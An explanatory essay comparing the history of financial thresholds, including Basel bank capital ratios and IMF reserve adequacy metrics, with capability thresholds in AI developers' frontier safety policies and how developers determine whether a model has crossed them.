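# What the history of financial thresholds teaches about AI capability thresholds

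## What are financial thresholds and AI capability thresholds?

In regulation, a threshold is a stated level of some quantity or ability at which a rule requires a response. Bank supervisors use thresholds to decide how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. Economists use them to judge whether a country holds enough foreign currency, and legislators use them to identify banks large enough to need special supervision. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI models have also written thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as providing real help with making a biological weapon, and states what protections a model with that ability needs. Legislators have added other AI thresholds, some based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

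The cut-off is the exact value at which a threshold is set. People who agree on what to measure can still disagree about the cut-off. For example, hardly anyone disputes that a bank's capital matters, but whether the minimum should be 8 or 15 percent is a separate question.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, not a sum of money kept in a vault. If a bank has 100 in loans, bonds and cash and owes 95 to depositors and other lenders, its capital is the remaining 5, which belongs to the shareholders.

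If borrowers default on loans worth 2, assets fall to 98, debts stay at 95 and capital shrinks to 3, so depositors lose nothing. If the loss is 6, the bank owns 94 and still owes 95, so it cannot repay everyone. Depositors who suspect this have a strong reason to withdraw while the bank can still pay in full, which is how a run starts. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, stress that shareholders' funds absorb a loss instantly, without any decision by a manager or a supervisor. Regulators also count some long-term debt as capital because its holders have agreed to be repaid after depositors, but ordinary debt of this kind absorbs losses only after the bank has failed.

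The simplest measure of safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposure. Here it is 5 divided by 100, or 5 percent. The Basel Committee, in which supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards, sets a minimum of 3 percent. But the ratio doesn't account for how risky a bank's assets are, so a bank full of government bonds faces the same requirement as a bank of the same size full of loans to casinos.

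Risk weights are the answer to that problem. The regulator multiplies each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk, then adds up the results. With some illustrative weights, the bank might look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

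The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, which here is 5 divided by 50, or 10 percent. The basic Basel minimum is 8 percent, a number negotiated in the 1980s, and further buffers are now added to it.

If the bank sells 20 of its government bonds and lends the money to companies, its leverage ratio stays at 5 percent. But its risk-weighted assets rise to 70, and its capital ratio drops to about 7.1 percent, below the 8 percent minimum. If the bank instead kept the assets in the original table and the weight on company loans fell from 100 to 75 percent, risk-weighted assets would fall to 40 and the capital ratio would rise to 12.5 percent, with no new capital and no safer loans. The weights therefore matter as much as the 8 percent minimum, and under one of the two Basel methods banks estimate some of the inputs with their own models.

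Either ratio can be the stricter one. For the bank in the table, the 8 percent risk-based rule requires capital of 4 and the 3 percent leverage rule requires 3. Esho and colleagues give the opposite case, a mortgage of 100 Swiss francs with a risk weight of 30 percent. The risk-based rule requires 2.4 francs of capital and the leverage rule requires 3.

### Foreign reserves

Countries have a similar problem with foreign money. A central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency but not foreign currency such as dollars, so it keeps reserves. *IMF Unveils New Way of Assessing Country Reserves* defines these as a central bank's foreign-currency assets plus its gold. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short.

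Suppose a country holds $30 billion in reserves and imports $10 billion of goods a month. By the traditional measure, it has three months of import cover, which sounds comfortable. But its banks and companies also owe foreign lenders $25 billion in loans due this year. The lenders get nervous and refuse to renew the loans. Residents notice and try to convert $10 billion of local savings into dollars. To hold the exchange rate, the central bank would have to sell $35 billion, which is $5 billion more than its reserves, even before importers need any dollars.

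Reserve adequacy means having enough foreign currency to meet a sudden loss of foreign funding like this one. The IMF based its own measure of adequacy on the outflows that countries had suffered while their currencies were under pressure. A country's total reserves can overstate what it could use. In some countries commercial banks keep foreign currency at the central bank to satisfy a regulation, and the IMF warns that this money may not be available in a crisis, since the banks would withdraw it if their deposits shrank.

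A government could hold far more reserves, but they cost money. How much it needs also depends on whether it would defend its currency or let it fall. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work, concluded that searching for one simple formula to fit all countries is probably futile, and that the right amount depends partly on how much risk a country's policymakers will tolerate.

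### One bank or the whole system

Financial rules have two aims, and a threshold that serves one may serve the other badly. Microprudential rules are meant to keep each institution sound. Macroprudential rules are meant to prevent distress across the whole financial system, because this damages the economy. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor worries about a large loss on each security separately. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio is acceptable, then sets the rules for each security according to how much it adds to that loss.

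The difference appears when all banks respond to danger in the same way. A bank that sees danger may prudently cut lending and sell assets, but if all banks do this, prices fall and all of them may end up worse off. *Macroprudential frameworks*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), likens purely microprudential standards to a speed limit that is the same for trucks and cars and takes no account of traffic.

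The 8 percent capital ratio and the 3 percent leverage ratio are mainly microprudential, since they apply to each bank individually. Macroprudential measures include special supervision above a set size, the extra capital that the largest global banks must hold, and the countercyclical buffer, an additional requirement that authorities can raise or lower as conditions change. Import cover for reserves fits neither label neatly because it concerns a country rather than a bank, but it is meant to keep a whole economy stable.

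AI capability thresholds are microprudential in form, because one developer tests one model against a description of a capability, but their purpose is to prevent harm to society at large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, addresses this mismatch in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that if one careful company paused, the least careful could set the pace of development.

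### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an AI ability that the developer believes would require stronger safeguards. These policies began as voluntary promises, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds.

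OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI model to severe harm, and describes the ability that would make that route possible. The framework uses two levels. An ability is "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented kind of danger.

The next step is to run evaluations, which are tests or studies of what a model can do or tends to do. Most are automated and have a preset score at which the model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies can follow, such as laboratory work or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better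 tools or prompting may later reveal more.

A group of senior staff at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test scores and makes a determination, which is the formal judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI describes this as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including the quality of the tests, so the scores alone do not decide it. The group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. A model with High ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development.

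OpenAI recently went through this whole sequence with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in the model. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra did have this ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Between those dates, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, so the procedure described above is from the April 2025 version.

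At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own.

### The four parts of a threshold

Every threshold, financial or AI, has a quantity that someone measures, a cut-off, a required response, and a person or body that decides whether the cut-off has been reached. The table shows these parts for four thresholds.

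| Threshold | Quantity measured | Cut-off | Required response | Who makes the determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital ratio | Capital divided by risk-weighted assets | 8% | Restore capital or reduce risk | The bank calculates, its supervisor checks |
| Import cover | Reserves divided by monthly imports | 3 months | Usually only advice to build up reserves | The government, often with IMF staff |
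| EU compute threshold | Computation used in training | 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) | Stricter legal duties for the developer | The developer counts and notifies the European Commission |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Ability to attack computer systems | A written description | Safeguards during development | OpenAI |

The last row is unusual because its cut-off is a paragraph of prose, and the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the model fits that description. The compute threshold avoids the difficulty of interpreting prose, because a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation and a developer can count them, but it is less closely linked to danger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve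 a closer look. In principle, they would prefer to state the acceptable probability and size of harm directly, as aviation regulators do. But nobody can yet estimate those figures reliably for AI, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

A complaint about a threshold usually concerns one of its four parts, and it helps to know which. For example, a bank's risk weights can be wrong even when its minimum ratio is reasonable, and an AI developer can describe the right ability but test for it badly.

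### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Critics call thresholds arbitrary all the time, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A threshold can be groundless, meaning that there is no reason to draw a line anywhere on the quantity it measures. For example, a rule that doubled the capital requirement for banks with headquarters above ten storeys would be groundless, and moving the line to twelve storeys would not fix it.

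More often a threshold is inexact, meaning there is a good reason to draw a line but not to draw it at that precise point. A bank with a capital ratio of 7.9 percent is hardly more likely to fail than one with 8.1 percent, yet only the first breaches an 8 percent minimum. Voting ages and speed limits are inexact in the same way, and most people accept them because a rule needs a definite cutoff to be usable.

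A threshold can also be bargained, meaning that parties who wanted different numbers negotiated where to set it. This describes the threshold's history, not how well it works. A bargained number may work well, and a number from a careful statistical study may work badly. If diplomats haggled over a ratio, that is a good reason to check whether it protects banks, but it is not evidence that it fails to.

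### "Data" or "decision"

Treating a threshold as data means treating its cut-off as a fact that research can discover. For example, water freezes at a particular temperature, which we can measure more precisely with better thermometers. If banks reliably survived above some capital ratio and failed below it, the right minimum would be a fact of this kind.

If a threshold is treated as a decision, its cut-off is a choice about which errors to accept. Imagine 1,000 banks, of which 50 will fail within two years. A cut-off of 6 percent would flag 30 of the 50, along with 40 healthy banks. A cut-off of 8 percent would flag 45, along with 300 healthy banks. The higher cut-off catches 15 more failures but also raises 260 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed failure does more than about 17 times the damage of a false alarm (260 divided by 15). Research supplies the counts and can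 help estimate the damage, but somebody still has to decide how much a lost deposit matters compared with a loan that a healthy bank never made.

Officials who set financial thresholds often admit that doing so takes judgment. Esho and colleagues, who work for the Basel Committee's secretariat, call setting capital requirements "as much art as science" and say it ultimately depends on judgment and one's own tolerance for risk. Koessler and colleagues find that setting an acceptable level of risk from AI requires similar choices about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty.

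With capability thresholds, the same question comes up again when a developer determines whether a model has reached one. The evidence about whether a given model can do what the description says is often lopsided. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having reached a threshold only because it could not show that they hadn't. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer in that position has to choose between the risk of unnecessary safeguards and the risk of missing a dangerous model before it knows whether the model has reached the threshold.

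## Where did the rules for national reserves come from, and did they work?

Governments had to weigh two harmful errors against each other long before AI developers did. A country with too few reserves can run out in a crisis, while one with too many ties up money that could have repaid debts. Economists have proposed three main rules for how much is enough, and the rules often give different answers.

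A hypothetical country illustrates the size of the difference. It has $30 billion in reserves, imports $60 billion a year and exports $55 billion a year. It owes foreigners $40 billion in short-term debt, which is due within a year. Foreigners also hold $50 billion of its shares, bonds and longer-term loans, which the IMF calls other portfolio liabilities. Its broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy, is $150 billion.

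### Three months of imports

Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed but adjustable exchange rates, which followed the Second World War, officials usually measured reserves by how many months of imports they could pay for. Aizenman and Genberg (2012) report in *Research on the Demand for International Reserves* that three to four months was considered reasonable.

Measuring reserves against imports made sense because little money crossed borders except for trade. If a country's exports collapsed, it could pay for imports out of reserves for a while. Without reserves, it had to cut spending until imports fell to what it could afford, which meant a recession. The more a country traded, the larger this shock could be.

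The postwar dollar shortage was also still recent. *International Currency and Reserve Plans*, by the Yale economist Robert Triffin, put the gold and dollar deficit of countries outside the United States at nearly $11 billion in 1947. Their gold and dollar holdings fell by nearly $6 billion between 1946 and 1948, then rose by $8 billion over the next five years.

None of this explains why the rule is three months of imports. The IMF's *Assessing Reserve Adequacy* (2011) found little empirical support for choosing three months over two or six. It also described the scenario behind the rule, in which every inflow of foreign money stops, as rather drastic for all but the poorest countries. Insuring imports is also awkward, because they generally fall in a crisis, when the country can no longer finance them.

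The invented country imports 5 a month, so its reserves cover six months. That is 200 percent of what the rule requires.

The rule has lasted best where its original assumptions still hold. Csavas and Csom-Biro found that countries with capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, are more likely to use the rule.

### Debt due within a year

In the 1990s, foreign lenders became a bigger danger to many countries than a bad year for exports. Korea's short-term debts, including those of its banks, were more than three times its reserves in December 1996. During the Asian financial crisis the following year, Korea and Thailand let their reserves, net of other commitments, fall almost to zero. Pressure on their currencies grew much worse once investors noticed.

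Greenspan (1999) gave these figures in *Mr Greenspan discusses recent trends in the management of foreign exchange reserves*, a speech he made as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He was promoting an idea from Pablo Guidotti, Argentina's deputy finance minister, that countries should be able to live for a year without new foreign borrowing. In practice, a country's usable reserves should exceed all its foreign-currency debt due in the next twelve months, assuming lenders renew none of it. This became known as the Guidotti-Greenspan rule.

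The invented country has reserves of 30 against 40 of such debt, or 75 percent. Its reserves are twice what the import rule requires, but 10 short of covering the debt.

It could close that gap without acquiring more dollars, by replacing 10 of its short-term debt with long-term loans. Greenspan wanted to encourage this, and suggested a further test under which a country's foreign debts should have an average maturity above some threshold, such as three years. Long-term lenders who want to leave during a crisis can't just wait for their loans to come due. They have to sell at a loss, so they bear part of the cost. Long-term loans usually carry higher interest, but Greenspan regarded the extra cost as an insurance premium that was often worth paying. Aizenman and Genberg note that the economist Dani Rodrik later found it surprising that developing countries had built up expensive reserves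 but hadn't tried harder to reduce their short-term debt.

According to the IMF, the one-year cut-off comes mostly from the definition of short-term debt, for which statisticians already used a twelve-month limit. A crisis can be much shorter or longer than a year, and lenders typically renew a good part of their loans even in bad times.

Greenspan hoped to move beyond the simple rule to a standard he called "liquidity at risk", modelled on the methods large banks use to estimate possible losses. A country would estimate its need for foreign currency under many possible combinations of exchange rates, commodity prices and borrowing costs. It would then hold enough reserves to have a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, of avoiding new borrowing for a year.

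This would have improved on the debt rule in one respect, because that rule treats two countries with identical debts the same even if one depends on oil exports and faces very different risks. But someone would still have had to choose the 95 percent figure, and the calculation needs credible probabilities for rare events. Greenspan accepted that most emerging economies could not yet do the calculation. He called the simpler rule "probably a good place to start", but warned that countries would look for ways around it and that it did not address residents moving their savings abroad.

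### The IMF's composite metric

Short-term debt, the basis of the debt rule, was a poor guide to reserve losses in the 2008 crisis. When the IMF compared emerging economies' short-term debt in 2007 with the reserves they lost in the worst six months of the crisis, debt explained only about 3 percent of the variation in losses. Armenia, Ecuador, Malaysia and Morocco each lost reserves worth more than 70 percent of their short-term debt. They had little such debt, and the money seems to have left by other routes. Reserve losses in the Baltic countries and Bulgaria, which had a lot of short-term debt, averaged less than 10 percent of that debt.

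IMF staff therefore built a measure in 2011 that covers four ways a country can run short of foreign currency. Foreign lenders can refuse to renew short-term debt, other foreign investors can sell their assets, residents can move their deposits abroad, and export earnings can fall.

To estimate the size of each outflow, the staff collected past episodes of "exchange market pressure". These are periods when an index combining reserve losses, currency depreciation and rising interest rates was more than 1.5 standard deviations from its average. For each route, they ranked the yearly percentage changes during these episodes and took the tenth percentile, a loss so bad that only one episode in ten was worse. They did this separately for countries with fixed and floating exchange rates, then adjusted the results and rounded them into weights:

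| Source of outflow | Observed loss, fixed rate | 2011 weight, fixed rate | Observed loss, floating rate | 2011 weight, floating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | 24.4% | 30% | 24.4% | 30% |
| Other portfolio liabilities | 27.6% | 15% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Broad money | 12.4% | 10% | 7.1% | 5% |
| Exports | 8.9% | 10% | 2.3% | 5% |

Most of the weights are close to the data, but for other portfolio liabilities under a fixed exchange rate, the staff observed a loss of 27.6 percent and chose a weight of 15 percent. They explained that a different estimation method pointed to a lower weight there and a higher one on short-term debt. They also wanted round numbers, to avoid implying false precision.

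That weight didn't last. The IMF's *Assessing Reserve Adequacy* (2013) reported that foreign holdings of shares in emerging economies had fallen by an average of 26 percent in 2008, and proposed adding 5 percentage points to the weight on other portfolio liabilities. The IMF's *Guidance Note on the Assessment of Reserve Adequacy and Related Considerations* (2016) includes the increase. With these revised weights, the invented country looks like this:

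| Source of outflow | Amount | Fixed-rate weight | Weighted amount | Floating-rate weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | 40 | 30% | 12 | 30% | 12 |
| Other portfolio liabilities | 50 | 20% | 10 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Broad money | 150 | 10% | 15 | 5% | 7.5 |
| Exports | 55 | 10% | 5.5 | 5% | 2.75 |
| Total | | | 42.5 | | 29.75 |

The country's reserves of 30 are about 71 percent of the total if its exchange rate is fixed and 101 percent if it floats. The total is smaller with a floating rate because the currency falls when investors rush out, so the assets they sell bring them fewer dollars. A government that has promised a fixed rate must supply the dollars at the old price.

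The weights also matter, though less than the exchange rate does. The original 2011 weights give 75 and 110 percent. Using the raw observed losses as weights, without rounding or judgment, would have given 64 and 114 percent.

The method deliberately resembles the capital rules for banks, in that it weights each item and then requires a percentage of the weighted total. The IMF called the weighted total a "better ruler" and treated the amount of reserves a country needs, as measured by that ruler, as a separate question. The staff could admit that the tenth percentile was "essentially arbitrary" because only the relative sizes of the weights matter at this stage. If a more extreme percentile had doubled all four weights, the staff could have halved the required percentage and asked every country for the same reserves.

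Setting the required percentage takes judgment. IMF staff chose 100 to 150 percent after looking at past crises. The estimated probability of a crisis fell as reserves rose, but it fell little further above 150 percent. Large drops in consumption occurred only in countries below the range. In the 2008 crisis, the median country lost reserves equal to 10 percent of its weighted total, and the country at the 95th percentile lost 50 percent.

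The figures for reserve losses alone would justify a requirement much lower than 100 percent, because hardly any country loses more than 50. The best argument for holding more is probably that a country cannot safely spend its reserves down to nothing. Several governments in 2008 were reluctant to use theirs at all because they feared that a falling total would frighten markets. But this argument rests on how investors behave, and we can't derive a specific requirement from it. The IMF expected the choice to be controversial and accepted that a country might reasonably hold more or less.

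The hypothetical country with a fixed exchange rate needs another 12.5 in reserves to reach the bottom of the range. It needs another 33.75 to reach the top, which is more than its current reserves.

### Did the rules predict trouble?

Reserves seem to help. Brazil and Russia suffered large outflows in both 1998 and 2008, and the IMF observed that only the 1998 outflows, when the two countries had lower reserves, turned into full-blown crises. Across emerging economies, consumption held up better in those with more reserves. Moving from low to moderate reserves helped much more than moving from moderate to high.

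It is harder to say which rule best measures whether a country has enough reserves. The evidence for the debt rule came from the crises of the 1990s. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Reserve Adequacy Assessments*, a chapter of its 2012 evaluation, records that the IMF endorsed the rule partly because it had given early warning of pressure on emerging-market currencies. In 2008, however, the rule was of very little use in predicting which countries would lose reserves.

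In the IMF's tests, the composite explained about 21 percent of the variation in reserve losses in 2008, against 3 percent for short-term debt. It also predicted exchange market pressure better than import cover, short-term debt or broad money did. In its 2013 paper, the IMF repeated the tests with more years of data and got much the same result. In a separate comparison of 44 emerging economies between 2008 and 2012, countries with reserves well below 100 percent of the composite generally suffered larger falls in consumption.

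There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. First, the IMF was testing its own measure, and the weights already reflected experience up to and during the 2008 crisis, so the test doesn't show that the measure could have forecast that crisis. Second, 21 percent is much better than 3 percent, but it leaves almost four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

The next market turmoil, between May and August 2013, was a fairer test. Several emerging economies came under pressure, including some with relatively high reserves. The IMF said this was because reserves can't fully make up for weak policies. A few members of its Executive Board raised the same cases when they discussed the paper. According to the IMF, they also recognised that the composite was never meant to measure a country's overall vulnerability.

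The harshest criticism came in 2020, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *It Is Time To Scrap the IMF’s Reserve Adequacy Metric*. At the end of 2019, Turkey scored 85 percent on the composite and China 82 percent, and a measure that ranks Turkey even slightly ahead of China is flawed. China had more than $3 trillion in reserves and less than $1.3 trillion of foreign debt in foreign currencies. Turkey had large foreign debts, and by the time of the article its reserves were negative after subtracting what it had borrowed.

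The article identifies broad money as the problem. Chinese households and companies keep enormous deposits in Chinese banks, and the composite counts these deposits as money that might leave the country. But large deposits usually go with high savings, and a country with high savings has less need to borrow abroad. On this view, the composite calls for more reserves in safer countries than in riskier ones.

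The IMF partly addressed this objection in its guidance, which halves the weight on broad money where capital controls make it hard for residents to move savings abroad. With an adjustment of this kind, China scored 133 percent, and IMF staff judged its reserves adequate. According to the article, however, many investment banks repeated the unadjusted figure and missed the qualifications. The adjustment also does not resolve the broader objection, because it does not apply to a country with large deposits and no capital controls.

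Broad money also matters a great deal in the invented country, where it contributes 15 of the 42.5 under a fixed rate, more than any other item. Capital controls would reduce that contribution to 7.5 and raise the country's score from 71 to 86 percent. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 15/176*, some IMF directors expressed concerns in 2015 about individual components and their weights, although most accepted the method.

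### Calculating the best amount

A more ambitious approach is to calculate how much a country should hold in reserves, based on their cost and what they prevent, instead of using a rule. For this, the IMF has mostly used a model that Olivier Jeanne and Romain Rancière published in 2006.

In this model, a government faces some chance each year of a "sudden stop", when foreign lenders refuse to renew short-term debt and the economy may also shrink. Reserves let people keep consuming during the crisis, but until then the reserves earn less than other assets would. The government chooses the level of reserves that gives its people the highest expected welfare, and it holds more if it dislikes risk more.

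Suppose reserves cost nothing to hold. The government would want enough to replace everything lost in the crisis, which for the invented country means 40 of debt plus any lost output. If output doesn't fall, the government needs 40, the amount the Guidotti-Greenspan rule requires. If the crisis also destroys 10 of output, it needs 50. When reserves are costly to hold, the government accepts some fall in consumption and holds less. The debt rule, which began as a practical suggestion at a seminar in Bonn, is therefore correct in this model if reserves cost nothing and output doesn't fall.

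The model gives different answers under other assumptions. Aizenman and Genberg report that it could justify reserves of around 10 percent of GDP for a typical emerging economy, but not the much larger reserves of emerging Asia. The economists Marta Ruiz-Arranz and Milan Zavadjil then added the effect of higher reserves on the interest rate that private borrowers pay abroad. With that one change, Asian reserves in 2007, excluding China's, were consistent with the model.

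The IMF's 2016 guidance reports that, for many emerging economies, the best level of reserves in the model is between 75 and 150 percent of the composite. For the invented country, that is roughly 32 to 64 under a fixed exchange rate and 22 to 45 under a floating one. The guidance adds that the results can change considerably with different assumptions about lost output, the chance of a sudden stop and aversion to risk.

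These assumptions are hard to pin down, as a rough calculation shows. The IMF estimated that between 2001 and 2007, holding reserves cost the median emerging economy about 2 percent of their value each year. At that rate, the extra 12.5 that would bring the fixed-rate country up to 100 percent of the composite costs 0.25 a year. If a crisis would do 10 of damage, the extra reserves pay for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 2.5 percentage points. The government can estimate the 0.25 reasonably well, but it has much less evidence for how much damage a crisis would do or how far the reserves would reduce the chance of one, and the answer depends on both.

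### What countries and the IMF did with the rules

Most countries did not treat any of the rules as a target. In 2009 nearly 60 percent of emerging economies held reserves worth more than three months of imports, more than their short-term debt and more than 20 percent of broad money, while only 5 percent were below all three levels. Many governments compared themselves with their neighbours, and the IMF worried that this could push reserves ever higher, since each country's increase raises the standard for the others. When it surveyed reserve managers in 2010, 91 percent of those who answered thought their reserves were "about right".

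The IMF's economists used the rules more, but in 2012 the Independent Evaluation Office found that their assessments of reserves in regular reviews of member countries often seemed pro forma. Staff relied on a few traditional ratios, especially reserves to short-term debt, and took too little account of each country's circumstances. They seldom used formal models, even though IMF researchers had written some of the best work on the subject. Officials in the countries under review often felt that the analysis added little to their own.

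The evaluators also found failures that a better formula might not have prevented. In several emerging economies, the preferred ratio, reserves to short-term liabilities, had been falling steadily before the 2008 crisis, but the IMF did not draw attention to this warning sign. In the evaluators' sample of advanced countries, the IMF did not discuss reserve adequacy between 2000 and 2007, because nearly everyone assumed that rich countries could always borrow. Some staff later put this down to a "lack in imagination". In some cases, staff also avoided the subject because the authorities were sensitive about it.

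The evaluators thought the new composite was better than the debt ratio, but they doubted that it or any other simple formula could suit every country.

The IMF largely agreed with them about the limits of formulas but kept its formula anyway. Its 2011 paper argues that a country's officials can check a simple ratio themselves, and economists can compare it across dozens of countries. If IMF staff think a country deserves different treatment, they can say so openly and explain why. Building every such exception into the formula could produce a "black box" whose results nobody can interpret. The staff followed this reasoning in 2013, when they kept the simple formula even though a more detailed version that separated shares from debt was slightly better at signalling crises. They did so partly because many countries lacked the data for the detailed version.

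This is a good defence of a rule of thumb as long as an economist who knows the country corrects the ratio's errors. A simple ratio can be badly wrong about a particular country, as the composite was about China, but such corrections keep the damage small. The evaluation found that they were often missing. Since 2016 the IMF has instructed its staff not to apply any of the ratios mechanically, and its recent work on Georgia is closer to what the evaluators wanted. According to the Georgian outlet GBC, the IMF estimated in 2026 that the country's best level of reserves was around 145 to 150 percent of the composite, at the top of the standard range, because of vulnerabilities specific to Georgia.

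## How did 8 percent become the standard for bank capital, and did it predict failure?

The IMF borrowed the design of its reserves measure from the capital rules for banks, but its staff published the losses behind each weight and admitted where they had used judgment. The Basel Committee gave no comparable reasons for its 8 percent minimum. The number came out of years of negotiation, mostly over what should count as capital.

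### Supervision without a minimum

For most of the twentieth century, American supervisors didn't want a minimum capital ratio. Bankers had an old rule of thumb that capital should be at least a tenth of deposits, but the Federal Reserve Board concluded in 1952 that no formula could replace judgment about a particular bank (Federal Reserve History, *Bank Capital Standards*, 2024). Twenty years later, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, still dismissed such ratios as "arbitrary formulas" (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, *Basel III A*, 2014).

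Supervisors compared each bank with similar banks instead. *The Evolving Complexity of Capital Regulation* (Herring, 2018) describes how the whole peer group's capital gradually fell while its risks grew, so a bank could match its peers and still become weaker every year. Equity at American banks fell from about 8 percent of total assets in 1960 to below 6 percent by 1975.

Bank failures in the 1970s changed the supervisors' minds. In 1981 they introduced minimum ratios of capital to total assets, which *Risk-Based Capital Rules* gives as 6 percent for community banks and 5 percent for large regional ones. They still judged the largest banks case by case. The OCC then lost a court case over whether it could call one bank's capital unsafe, and in 1983 Congress gave the agencies explicit power to set minimums. *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy* (Tufts and Moloney,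 2022) gives the resulting minimums, from 1985, as 5.5 percent for the better kinds of capital and 6 percent for total capital. The deposit insurer had proposed 9 percent. The OCC's acting head told Congress that raising the ratio this way might weaken the banking system, because it ignored differences in risk.

Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, part of his history of the Basel Committee, reports that in 1975 continental European countries tended to have risk-weighted capital ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio. Britain's Banking Act of 1979 required only that capital be "appropriate" and left the Bank of England to decide what that meant.

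*From Basel to bailouts* (2015) argues that most of Europe had regulated banks successfully since the Second World War by quite different means, including limits on new banks, liquidity rules, caps on deposit rates and close supervision. If that is right, making capital the main test was a bigger decision than choosing 8 percent.

### The bargain over what counts

In 1982 several Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, and many large banks had lent heavily to them. Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital but feared they would lose business to foreign rivals with lower requirements, especially Japanese banks. So the negotiations were meant from the start to make banks safer and competition fairer.

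According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024), Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested an international leverage ratio of 5 percent in 1984 to the central bank governors who met in Basel, but they rejected it. The Basel Committee kept comparing national systems and made slow progress. Then in January 1987 the United States and Britain announced their own agreement, which they extended to Japan later that year. The other members now faced a deal among three major financial centres, and by December the Committee had a common framework.

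The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) already contained the main elements of the later accord. It sorted assets into five risk weights and included banks' off-balance-sheet commitments. It weighted loans to other banks at 25 percent if they had a year or less to run and 100 percent if they had longer. The two central banks called this one-year dividing line "admittedly arbitrary", but defended it because it captured most of the genuinely short-term lending between banks.

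The definition of capital was much harder to settle than the weights. Each country's banks had built up different kinds of funds, and each government wanted its own kind to count. The Committee therefore split capital into two tiers. Tier 1 was mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves. Tier 2 held nearly everything else that a member had asked for, and could supply up to half of a bank's total capital.

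| Country | What it wanted | What the Committee agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Only equity should count | At least half of capital must be Tier 1 |
| France | Generous amounts of long-term debt | Subordinated debt, up to half the amount of Tier 1 |
| United States | Reserves against future loan losses | General reserves in Tier 2, with a planned limit if members could not agree on a definition |
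| Japan | Unrealised gains on shares | 45 percent of the gains in Tier 2 |

Subordinated debt ranks behind deposits for repayment. The Japanese request concerned shares that banks had bought long ago and still recorded at the purchase price. If a bank paid 10 for shares that are now worth 50, its published equity excludes the unrealised gain of 40.

A reasonable argument for counting this gain was that the bank could sell the shares in a bad year and use the profit to cover losses while staying open. But share prices fall, and the bank would owe tax on the sale. The Basel Committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987) therefore cut the gain by 55 percent, which leaves the 45 percent in the table. The passage gives these two reasons for a large discount but no calculation for choosing 55 percent rather than 50 or 60.

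The concession made a bank's capital depend on the stock market. Suppose the bank above has risk-weighted assets of 500 and Tier 1 capital of 22. Its unrealised gain of 40 adds 18, which brings its capital to 40, or 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. If share prices then halve, the gain shrinks to 15 and adds only 6.75. The capital ratio drops to 5.75 percent although no borrower has missed a payment. To get back to 8 percent without raising capital, the bank would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by more than a quarter, probably during a downturn. Japanese share prices did fall by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992.

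### Where the 8 came from

Choosing the ratio itself caused little trouble. According to Amrein, Goodhart's history says 8 percent "emerged naturally", since the Committee's analyses already put most banks between about 7 and 10 percent. Amrein also reports suggested targets of 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987.

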